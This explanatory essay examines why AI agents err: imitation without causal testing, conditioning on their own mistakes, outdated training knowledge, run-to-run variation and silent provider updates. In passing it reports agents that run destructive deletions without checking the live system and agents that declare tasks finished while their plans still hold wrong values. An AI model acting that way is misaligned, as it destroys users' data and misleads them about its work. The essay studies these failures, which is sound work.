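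In one of Yu's examples, adapted here to servers, two different worlds produce the same record. In the first, a restart command always revives a failing service, which otherwise stays down. In the second, the command does nothing. The service recovers by itself half the time, and engineers run the command only when a dashboard shows that it is about to recover. In both logs, a recovery follows every restart command, and the service stays down whenever nobody runs one. An agent that can't see the dashboard and runs the command every time will see the service recover every time in the first world and half the time in the second.

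In another example, the record shows only one of two available actions, and that action succeeds half the time. There are two possible worlds, and the untried action always succeeds in one and never in the other. A learner with only the record can't tell the worlds apart, so it has to try the new action with the same probability p in both. Compared with the best choice, its expected loss is (1 − p)/2 where the new action works and p/2 where it doesn't. The larger of these losses is at least 1/4 for any p, and it is 1/2 for a perfect imitator, which never tries the new action. A single trial of the new action would reveal which world the learner is in and allow a loss of zero, but no number of further demonstrations would reveal it.

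Some of the controllers Yu studies predict a future scene first and then infer the action that goes with it. Yu proves that, with perfect fitting and the same information, such a controller reproduces the same mix of actions as one that imitates directly, so predicting the scene first does not show that it has weighed the consequences of its action. To compare options, a controller must fix each candidate action in turn, predict what would follow, and pick the best result. An agent may write "deleting this will free 40 GB" before it issues the command without having made that comparison.

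Yu's proofs assume unlimited data and exact fitting, so they don't establish how well a particular trained system works. They do show that some facts about the effects of actions can be learned only by trying them or from sound causal assumptions. But the trial an agent would learn from may be the deletion itself. A test copy is a safe substitute only if it reproduces the connection in doubt. For example, if no production server uses the copied volume, deleting it doesn't show what deleting the original would do.

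### Training on the model's own choices

The direct remedy is to treat every past action as an intervention, do(a). An ordinary language model can't do this because it has no way to mark which parts of the text it wrote. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose training the network to make this distinction, a method they call counterfactual teaching.

The model forecasts the expert's action, then samples its own action from that forecast, and the sampled action goes into the record. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what she would have done, and the loss scores the model's forecast against her answer. The environment then responds to the model's action, and the loss scores the model's forecast of that response as usual. In the box game, the prize turns up in only half of the records in which the model chose box 1, so the model learns to forecast a probability of 1/2.

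This works only while the expert is there to answer. If the model opens box 2 and the expert in a recording opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A recording in which she opened box 2 doesn't help, because it comes from a game with the prize in the other place. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and pointed out that more recordings would not solve it.

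Training on rewards doesn't need the expert. The model acts, and its reward depends on what actually happens. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the frog −1, and looking inside a box before choosing reduces the reward by 0.1. A model that is sure the prize is in whichever box it picks would forecast a reward of 1 for opening a box immediately and 0.9 for looking first. The actual averages are 0 and 0.9, so training on rewards makes the model more likely to look first, regardless of its forecast.

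Developers who train agents by having them run commands and rewarding success supply much of what imitation lacks. How much depends on the practice environments. If every volume with "staging" in its name really is separate from production there, a model that assumes so is always right, and checking only uses up steps. If the reward comes from a set of software tests, damage outside those tests doesn't lower it. Developers also can't let a model practise by destroying working production systems, so it gets the least experience with the most harmful mistakes. A user therefore can't assume that a model trained this way will check before deleting something on her system.

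A model can also forecast only what the outside world will do, while a separate rule calculates the best action. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) examines when this gives good decisions. In each round, the model forecasts the symbol an opponent will play, and the decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected payoff under that forecast. The paper measures regret, which is how far the decision-maker's average payoff per round falls below that of the best single action in hindsight.

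If the opponent's moves come from the distribution that the model has learned, and the model has learned it perfectly, the expected regret is zero or less. Against an opponent who wants the model to fail, there is no such guarantee. For every model, there are payoffs and a sequence of moves that keep the regret high. Suppose a model always gives 1 a probability of 1/3 and 0 a probability of 2/3, and the decision-maker scores a point for each correct guess. The best response is to guess 0 every time, which is always wrong if the opponent keeps playing 1. (Mohri and colleagues have the opponent playing 0 in this example, but then every guess would be right.)

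Their repair tracks the regret as the sequence unfolds. When the regret gets too high, the model switches to forecasts based on how often each symbol has appeared so far, and the decision-maker adds some randomness to its responses. On data like the training data, the switch almost never happens, so the model's forecasts hardly change. But the repair needs the whole history, and Mohri and colleagues prove that some models that read only a fixed number of recent tokens cannot be repaired without a longer window. In a small test with sequences of 1,024 binary symbols, a repaired transformer had vanishing regret on all eight sources they tried.

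These results show that a good next-token predictor can support good decisions, provided that the situation resembles the training data or something detects that it doesn't. But the decision-maker in this setting knows the payoffs and sees the opponent's move after every round, so it can work out what every other action would have earned. An agent that restarts a server lacks this advantage, because it sees only what happens after the restart.

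### Models that read their own mistakes

Researchers have tested what models do with their own earlier output by altering it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary matching common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

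To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but became less accurate as the share of errors grew. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and found that making models larger did not reduce it.

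In this task, the hidden fact is more likely to be the kind of writer than the value of a word, because the whole dictionary is in the prompt. A page of wrong sums is good evidence that whoever wrote it is bad at sums, so an accurate prediction of the text that follows should include more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the models drift towards a "personality that makes errors". If this is right, giving an agent all the relevant facts prevents false certainty about the volume but doesn't stop mistakes in a session from leading to more mistakes.

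Reasoning models did much better. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that think before answering were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards may have made these models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Models without reward training also improved when the researchers cut older turns from the prompt, but that is possible only when the task doesn't require those turns. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because they made new errors while checking.

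Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, cast doubt on whether reasoning solves the problem. They put wrong draft solutions by other models into the prompt and told 11 reasoning models to check them before solving each question themselves. On ten hard questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52 to 18 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89 to 88 per cent, and to 86 with two drafts. Most of the models did not regain their original accuracy when told that the draft was wrong, and in an arithmetic puzzle their new solutions still resembled the draft in structure.

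The two findings are compatible because the reasoning models in the running-sum task didn't refer back to their earlier answers, while Cheng and colleagues' models had to read the draft. Like Cheng and colleagues' models, an agent usually has to read what it has already done. The small drop for GPT-5 suggests that stronger models are much better at resisting the draft's influence, at least in mathematics.

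Neither experiment tests whether a model treats its own unsupported statement as evidence, as in the staging example. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) comes closer by citing a finding that models become more confident in an answer when they see that they gave it earlier. Conditioning on their own output would produce this effect, even though the earlier answer contains no new information.

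*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that an agent's preference shifted towards its second-choice action when experimenters inserted into its reasoning a single sentence claiming that the action was correct. Comparison with a neutral sentence of similar form showed that the shift was mainly due to the claim, and the shift was smaller late in the reasoning. The experimenters wrote the sentence, but a model's own wrong guess would occupy the same place in the text.

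A session can still succeed after an agent makes an error. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. They also recovered from the later error in 56.8 per cent of cases, and in 76 per cent when it was of the same type. In successful runs, agents recovered from 71.9 per cent of their errors on average, against 37.8 per cent in failed runs, partly because a run with an unrepaired error is less likely to succeed.

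*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites a statistical model, fitted to data from software-repair tasks, in which errors are 7.1 times as frequent on a retry if the failed attempt is still in the context. But the paper also notes that clearing the context removes the diagnosis along with the bad example, so deleting errors from the record is not always best.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's record disagrees with the world. The researchers stopped agents partway through a task, edited the record, and let another model continue. In one set of tasks, the first agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. The second model got 66 per cent of the next few entries right when a truthful note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51 per cent when the note contained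 no information. When the researchers instead rewrote the record so that the first agent seemed to have entered the correct value, the share fell from 50 to 44 per cent. Both edits put the correct value in the text, but they differed in position and apparent author as well as in truthfulness, so the false claim of success may not fully explain the different results.

In other tasks, the first agent had just called a tool to change a database. The researchers varied whether the tool's reply reported success and whether the database actually contained the change. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete.

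| Tool's reply in the record | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

In both columns, the models did better when the tool's reply was true. The harm from false replies shows how much these models relied on the record when they could have queried the database, although a false reply from a tool is a different problem from a false sentence written by the model.

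The researchers created these disagreements deliberately. But in the original, unedited runs of the planning tasks, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and 393 of the plans still contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. The confirmation was accurate because the tool had stored what the agent sent. Similarly, a cloud provider's message that it has deleted a volume is accurate whether or not production was using the volume. The important check has to happen before the command, and it has to query the cloud account for the systems currently using the volume.

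## Training cutoffs: acting on a present system with knowledge of the past

An agent querying the cloud account has to write a command that the account's software accepts today. Its model learned such commands from text that people wrote before the training cutoff, the date after which no data entered the model's training. Developers often publish this date, but much of what the model learned about a given source may be years older, so the model may have missed changes made well before the cutoff.

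### The effective cutoff

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model fits best. One model can have a different effective cutoff for each source. In the paper's example, someone asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but the model learned the 2022 tax code.

"Dated Data" measured each model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia using about 5,000 of its most edited articles, with a copy of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. It calculated each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every copy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. The effective cutoff was the month with the lowest average perplexity.

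Three early open models had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. The training data of RedPajama, a later open model, included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best fitted the articles as they stood in mid-2019. The developers of FalconRW excluded the Wikipedia site from its training data, yet the model still best fitted the articles as they stood in about January 2020.

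Cheng and colleagues found two causes. The first is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Most developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and a crawl made in 2023 picks up pages that people copied from Wikipedia years before. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

The second cause is incomplete deduplication, the step in which developers remove repeated text. Their programs missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, so the data could contain several copies of an old version of an article but usually only one of the newest. The three models with the accurate cutoff show that the number of copies matters, because the developers of their training data deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. A version of one of these models trained on deduplicated data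 had an earlier effective cutoff.

These models are now old, but the problem persists in some newer ones. OLMo-2, an open model, has a stated cutoff of December 2023. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reports that text from the committee that sets US interest rates stops appearing in the model's main training data in November 2022, more than a year earlier.

A model can also have learned a newer fact and still answer with an older one. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 on questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The model's cutoff was September 2022, but its answers agreed best with the facts of 2019. Further training on answers from 2022 improved its score for that year by up to 62 per cent. The researchers had chosen training questions that the model already had some chance of answering correctly, so the improvement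 suggests that it had learned many of the newer facts but did not use them by default.

### Several breaks in one model

Cheng and colleagues' method needs a model's probabilities, which many companies do not release. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used only written answers in *LLMLagBench*. They collected 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week, and told each model to reply "I don't know" if it could not answer. They had another language model score the answers from 0 to 2, then used a statistical method to look for dates at which the average score dropped.

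| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops | Declined to answer after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |
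| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues call intermediate drops like the first one partial cutoffs, and suggest they may correspond to separate stages of training.

Their own results give a reason to doubt this explanation. At least eleven models from nine developers have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and it is unlikely that nine companies all finished a stage of training then. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may have used the same web data. The later drops are better evidence about individual models, since several fall close to the developer's stated cutoff. The drops also depend on more than the stated cutoff, because the two Gemma models have the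 same stated cutoff but different measured ones.

All five models gave an earlier cutoff than their developers state. A model's training text can only describe the cutoffs of earlier chatbots, which may be why GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5. Asking a model is therefore a poor way to learn its cutoff. The developer's date also has limits, because it applies to only one version of a model, and the version offered under a given name can change. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) finds that pretraining data also shape which year a model treats as current, so an agent needs today's date in its prompt.

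### Nine old texts for every new one

Suppose a company manages its storage with a command-line tool. In version 2, the command "prune" lists unused volumes. Since version 3, "prune" deletes them, and "prune --dry-run" lists them. Version 3 came out before the model's cutoff, but the tool had already been popular for years. Among the training texts in which someone wants to list unused volumes, 9,000 use "prune" and 1,000 use "prune --dry-run".

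If nothing in the prompt indicates the version, a model that matches these texts gives the old form a probability of 9,000 / 10,000, or 0.9. This is a good estimate of how often people have written the old form, but on a machine with version 3 the old form deletes the volumes. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the old form's probability to 0.99.

Naming the version in the prompt helps if the training texts connect it with the new form. Suppose "version 3" appears in 200 of the 1,000 new-form texts and in 100 of the 9,000 old-form texts, perhaps in complaints from people whose scripts had deleted something. Among texts that mention version 3, the old form's share is only 100 / 300, or 0.33. If people rarely mention the version when they write the command, the model has little evidence linking the version to either form.

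If version 3 of the tool came out after the model's training data ended, none of the training texts describe the new behaviour. Naming the version doesn't give the model the missing facts, though the model might guess them correctly. The prompt has to include the new information, for example in the tool's release notes. The user may see the same wrong command whether the change came before or after the cutoff, so she can't tell from the command alone which problem she has.

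### Outdated library calls

Researchers have studied these problems mostly in software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that programmers call. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, name functions from descriptions, and recall the parameters, or inputs, that functions accept. The table gives average scores for functions that stayed the same across the versions and for those that appeared, disappeared or changed.

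| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Scores on changed functions were worst for the newest library versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that earlier benchmarks had found something similar. Cipollone and colleagues found the decline even in models whose training cutoff came after every version they tested, so the cutoff alone doesn't explain it. One would expect such a decline if the training data include the new forms but contain many more examples of the old ones.

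Telling the models which version to use made no measurable difference. This may be because programmers usually record the version in a separate file, so the code itself doesn't show which version a call belongs to. In a repeat of the PyTorch tests with reasoning switched on, three models scored higher overall, but the gap between their scores on unchanged and changed functions still widened at the same rate.

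Giving the model a description of the function raised accuracy on missing calls by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues take this as evidence that models can use documentation. But the description, from which they had removed the function's name, mainly told the model which function the programmer wanted, so the gain doesn't show that documentation corrects an outdated parameter.

They also attribute the decline more to confusion between versions than to invention, but the results for parameters fit that explanation poorly. When GPT-5.5 listed the parameters of functions that had changed, 4 to 6 per cent of its answers, depending on the library, belonged to a different version. Another 6 to 16 per cent did not appear in any recorded version.

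### Does the agent look?

The best reply to these findings is that an agent doesn't have to rely on what its model learned. It can check the tool's version, read the installed help text, and query the live account. Cipollone and colleagues tested models without any tools, so their results are little evidence about an agent that does this routinely. An agent that read the help text for version 3 would have the information it needs to avoid the "prune" mistake.

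But something has to prompt the agent to look. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an outdated call often still runs, so the agent gets no error message. For example, the old "prune" command runs without error on version 3.

The last column of the LLMLagBench table gives some idea of how reliably models decline questions they lack the information to answer. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 per cent of the questions about events after its last measured drop, even though the prompt invited it to say "I don't know". The need for newer information is harder to detect when a question doesn't mention a recent event. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether a certain level of lead in workers' blood required action. The level was the limit in European rules from February 2024, but the model's answer used older, less protective American standards and didn't indicate that its information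 might be out of date.

*Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents that could search a system's documentation before writing data to it. Agents with no previous experience of the system always searched it when the documentation was the only source for the fields they had to fill in. When the meaning of a number had changed, they searched in only 70 per cent of runs. The second case resembles "prune", which looks the same in both versions but does something different in each.

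Agents with experience of an earlier version tended to stop searching and copy their old call. Most of those that failed neither looked up the new usage nor read back what they had written. Qwen3.8-Flash checked the stored result after every write and nearly always recovered from its mistakes, while MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash never checked when the documentation was complete. The results show that already having a plausible answer can stop an agent from looking for a better one, but they don't show how often an agent would check a habit that its model learned in training, because the outdated information here came from an earlier task.

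An agent can also search for the wrong thing. In a case from *BeyondSWE* (2026), an agent had to repair a project that used an old version of Django, a framework for building websites. The agent assumed that a newer setting applied and searched for evidence about it without first checking which version the project had installed. Its change made the project's tests fail. The online documentation could be accurate but not apply to the version this project used.

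### When the documentation contradicts the training

A model may find the right page and still not follow it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models information about 270 changes made to Python libraries after the models' cutoffs. They first checked whether the resulting code used the change at all, even incorrectly, and then whether the code that used it would run.

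| Information in the prompt | Used the change at least partly | Ran, among those that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the change | 75% | 43% |
| Description and full documentation | 93% | 66% |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough success rate of 32 per cent with the description alone and 62 per cent with the documentation. Asking the models to reason and then check their code against the documentation raised the last figure in the table from 66 to about 74 per cent, with most of the gain coming from the check.

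Ashik and colleagues attribute many of the failures to a conflict between the prompt and what the models had learned. Such conflicts seem to matter, since changes to existing functions caused the most trouble. Even with the documentation, only 58 per cent of the code that used these changes ran. But only 64 per cent ran for new functions, where the models had no old usage to fall back on, so much of the problem was that these models wrote faulty code. All of them had cutoffs before December 2023 and many were small. Current models may do much better.

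Code that runs can still be wrong, as "prune" shows. A stricter test is whether the code avoids deprecated functions, which still work but which the library's developers advise against using. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) compared several ways of adapting models to a particular software version. One memory-based method passed 74 per cent of tests when deprecated functions were allowed and 45 per cent when they were not. For a method that retrieved documentation, the difference was less than 4 percentage points. Retrieval seems to help models avoid deprecated functions, even if it does not make all their code correct.

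### What a newer cutoff would fix

Retraining on newer data can teach a model about changes made after its old cutoff. It also adds examples of earlier changes that were rare in the old data. When asked to name PyTorch functions that had changed, GPT-5.1 was right 55 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 84 per cent. The newer model differs in other ways too, so more recent data may explain only part of the gain.

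The old texts don't disappear, however. Suppose people now write 500 texts a month with "prune --dry-run" and none with the old form. After a year there are 7,000 new texts against the same 9,000 old ones, and a model trained on all of them still gives the old form a probability of 0.56. The two forms would be equally likely only after 16 months. Developers could speed this up by removing old pages or by repeating new ones, as the Pile repeats Wikipedia.

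A newer cutoff can make things worse for a company that still runs version 2, because as the new form becomes more common in the training data, the model is more likely to produce "prune --dry-run", which version 2 may not accept. Telling the model to ignore recent developments isn't a reliable remedy. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which three models were told to answer as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. With a plain instruction, the models succeeded on 65 to 81 per cent of direct factual questions. When later events affected the answer only indirectly, they chose the correct answer for the earlier date in 39 to 62 per cent of cases.

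However recent the cutoff, training data cannot establish which version a particular machine has installed or whether production is using a volume this afternoon. An agent that runs "prune" on version 3 and then checks the list of volumes will detect its mistake only after the volumes have been deleted.

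## Different answers to the same request: run-to-run variation and silent updates

Suppose the user tests her agent on a copy of the company's storage account, and it correctly lists the unused volumes with "prune --dry-run". A week later she makes the same request, and the agent writes "prune". The prompt, the tool and the model's name haven't changed. The model may always have been liable to give either answer, in which case more test runs might have shown her both. Or the provider may have changed the system behind that name since her test, which earlier testing could not have revealed.

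### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle the answer

Most variation is deliberate, because the program draws tokens at random. "Temperature 0" means always taking the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but with hosted models it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the problem to rounding.

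Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition. A computer that keeps three significant digits can therefore get two different totals for 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 and rounding gives 1000 again. If it adds the small numbers first, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab got 102 different totals by adding the same eight numbers in different orders.

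A language model's scores come from very long sums, so they depend on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. According to Thinking Machines Lab, running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which of the graphics chip's parallel cores finishes first. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that results vary because nobody can predict which core will finish first. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives the same result to the last digit.

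The order depends instead on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can do all the adding for its own share of the requests. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. The scores for one user's prompt therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, although no information from other users' prompts gets into hers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about another program for serving models, gives the same explanation.

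These differences are tiny, and at temperature 0 they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose that after writing "prune", the model gives a score of 3.001 to ending the command there and 3.000 to continuing with "--dry-run". A rounding difference of 0.002 is enough to reverse the order, and the command then deletes nothing. At temperature 1 the same difference would barely change the odds, which are about even. Two runs that differ by this one token can go on to produce very different results.

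Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, an open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match in full less than 8 per cent of the time. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", which are both true because Queens is part of New York City.

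To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 runs then gave the same text, but the new operations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the new operations, or 42 after some improvement. Thinking Machines Lab attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code. LMSYS has since built on the method in its own software. But a different chip or software version can still round differently, so identical output is guaranteed only on one fixed setup.

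Rounding differences can disrupt training as well as change the wording of answers. When developers train a model on rewards, one program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers didn't correct for this mismatch. When they made the two programs agree exactly, training went smoothly without the correction.

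### Repeatable output can be wrong every time

With the fix in place and the temperature at 0, the model in the "prune" example would write the old form in every run, because it gave that form a probability of 0.9. On a machine with version 3 of the tool, it would delete the volumes every time. If a user ran the test ten times, the ten identical commands would provide no more information than one, though the user might take them as ten confirmations.

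At temperature 1, the chance that at least one of the ten runs includes "--dry-run" is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. If the runs disagreed, she would know that the model can produce either command. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested also relies on disagreement. It generates two answers and abstains if they differ, so it is useless if the two answers have to be the same. Even when the runs are sampled, agreement doesn't prove that the answer is correct. If the model gave the old form a probability of 0.99, all ten runs would agree on it about 90 per cent of the time.

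Repeatable output is more useful for finding out why something happened. After an agent deletes the wrong folder, an engineer can regenerate the command if she has the same setup and the exact text of the session, including any times and file sizes the tools returned. She can then remove one line from the prompt and see whether the command changes, and she can rule out server load as the cause of any difference.

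It would also make changes to the served system easy to detect. If a saved prompt had always produced exactly the same answer, a single different answer would show that the system had changed. Most providers' servers do not work this way, so outsiders have to use statistics to distinguish a change from ordinary variation.

### What a model's name refers to

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, distinguish snapshots from aliases. A snapshot is one fixed version of a served model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias, such as gpt-5, is a name the provider can point at a different snapshot. DeepSeek has offered a model under the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and its release notes record ten releases under that name over nineteen months. A program that sent its requests to deepseek-chat throughout that period would have used a succession of models without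 any change to its code.

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get from a system and that the provider has not publicly linked to a named version and a date. By this definition, a new model behind an alias is not a silent update if the provider discloses what changed and when in its release notes, as DeepSeek did for the releases that Abraham and Bucknall count. The change can still surprise a company whose engineers don't read the notes.

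Pinning, which means using a snapshot's identifier instead of an alias, protects a user from this kind of change. But the provider can change other parts of the service while the snapshot's name stays the same. These may include a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text), filters that block some requests, rules that send easy questions to a cheaper model, and limits on how long the model reasons.

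Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that users of Grok on the social network X received a version with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. Public statements from xAI, Grok's maker, and one of its staff blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. By these accounts, the changes were to the instructions given to the model, so pinning a model version would not by itself have prevented them.

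The same model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own service does not. Of the seven companies they looked at that host other developers' models, only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can change its output.

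Providers have good reasons to change their systems, such as fixing faults, speeding up their servers, and responding to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Chauvin and colleagues add that some might quietly serve a lower-precision version to save money, or a lighter model at busy times. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* points out that attempts to improve a large model can have unintended consequences, because developers often can't foresee everything a change will affect. A user who pins a snapshot avoids these side effects but may miss the fixes.

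### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) contains the best-known measurements of such changes. It compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the dispute over the results is relevant to any comparison of two versions. The table gives some of the GPT-4 results from the revised version of the paper.

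| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, when asked to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| The same, when asked only for the answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Programs that passed their tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same, after removing text that wasn't code | 52% | 70% |
| Questions answered correctly through a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
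| Harmful questions answered when put as a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |

The first version of the paper tested the models only on prime numbers. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this made a change in the models' usual answer look like a loss of skill. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) reports their finding that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". The decline disappeared when the models were tested on 500 composite numbers.

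In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent. The June version answered "composite" about 99 per cent of the time and scored close to that. But the March version scored 84 per cent when asked to reason step by step, so it was not simply guessing. The objection applies to the first test but does not explain the revised result.

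Most of the decline comes from the loss of step-by-step reasoning. When asked for it, the March version wrote replies averaging 638 characters, while the June version gave no reasoning and wrote about four. Without the reasoning, the gap between the two versions was less than 9 points. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the paper in AI as Normal Technology. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues more broadly that a model can have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later summarized their findings, saying that they found no evidence of lost capability and that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. Because the June version wrote out no reasoning, the experiment can't establish whether it could still have worked through the problem.

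The programming results are clearer. The June version put chat formatting marks around its code, though the prompt had asked for the code only, and the marks made the programs fail. Once Chen and colleagues removed them, the June version did better than the March version. A company that ran the model's output directly would have seen its system break even though the model had become better at programming.

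Agents are especially sensitive to such changes because software acts on the exact text they produce. The search agent in the table required each command to be in a fixed format, which the March version often didn't follow. In one case it had found the right answer, but the surrounding program couldn't read it and returned an error. The jump from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent therefore may not reflect much greater knowledge in the June version. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers were different, because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones.

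Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs, though only for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Between the March and June versions, 27 per cent of its answers changed. When they ran each version twice, 2.8 per cent of answers differed for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. Variation between runs therefore can't account for most of the change.

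OpenAI offered the two snapshots under separate, dated names, so the study did not show that it had secretly swapped models. But users had no account of what had changed between the snapshots. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker. He thought it more likely that people were noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. Still, he considered the missing release notes perhaps the biggest story, and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changes in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways".

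### Detecting a change from outside

Repeating a study like this every day would be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper test, which uses probabilities instead of answers. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record these logarithms. They do this ten times, and ten times again later. For each token, they average the logarithms over each set of ten, and then calculate how far the averages have moved:

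S = (1/n) Σᵢ |average for token i before − average for token i after|

Here n is the number of tokens. If one of two tokens goes from −0.50 to −0.80 and the other goes from −1.20 to −0.90, both have moved by 0.30, so S is 0.30.

Rounding alone makes the logarithms fluctuate, so S is rarely zero even when nothing has changed. To test whether 0.30 is unusual, the researchers pool the twenty replies, split them at random into two sets of ten, and recalculate S. They repeat this many times. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.30, ordinary variation would produce a value that large about 1 per cent of the time.

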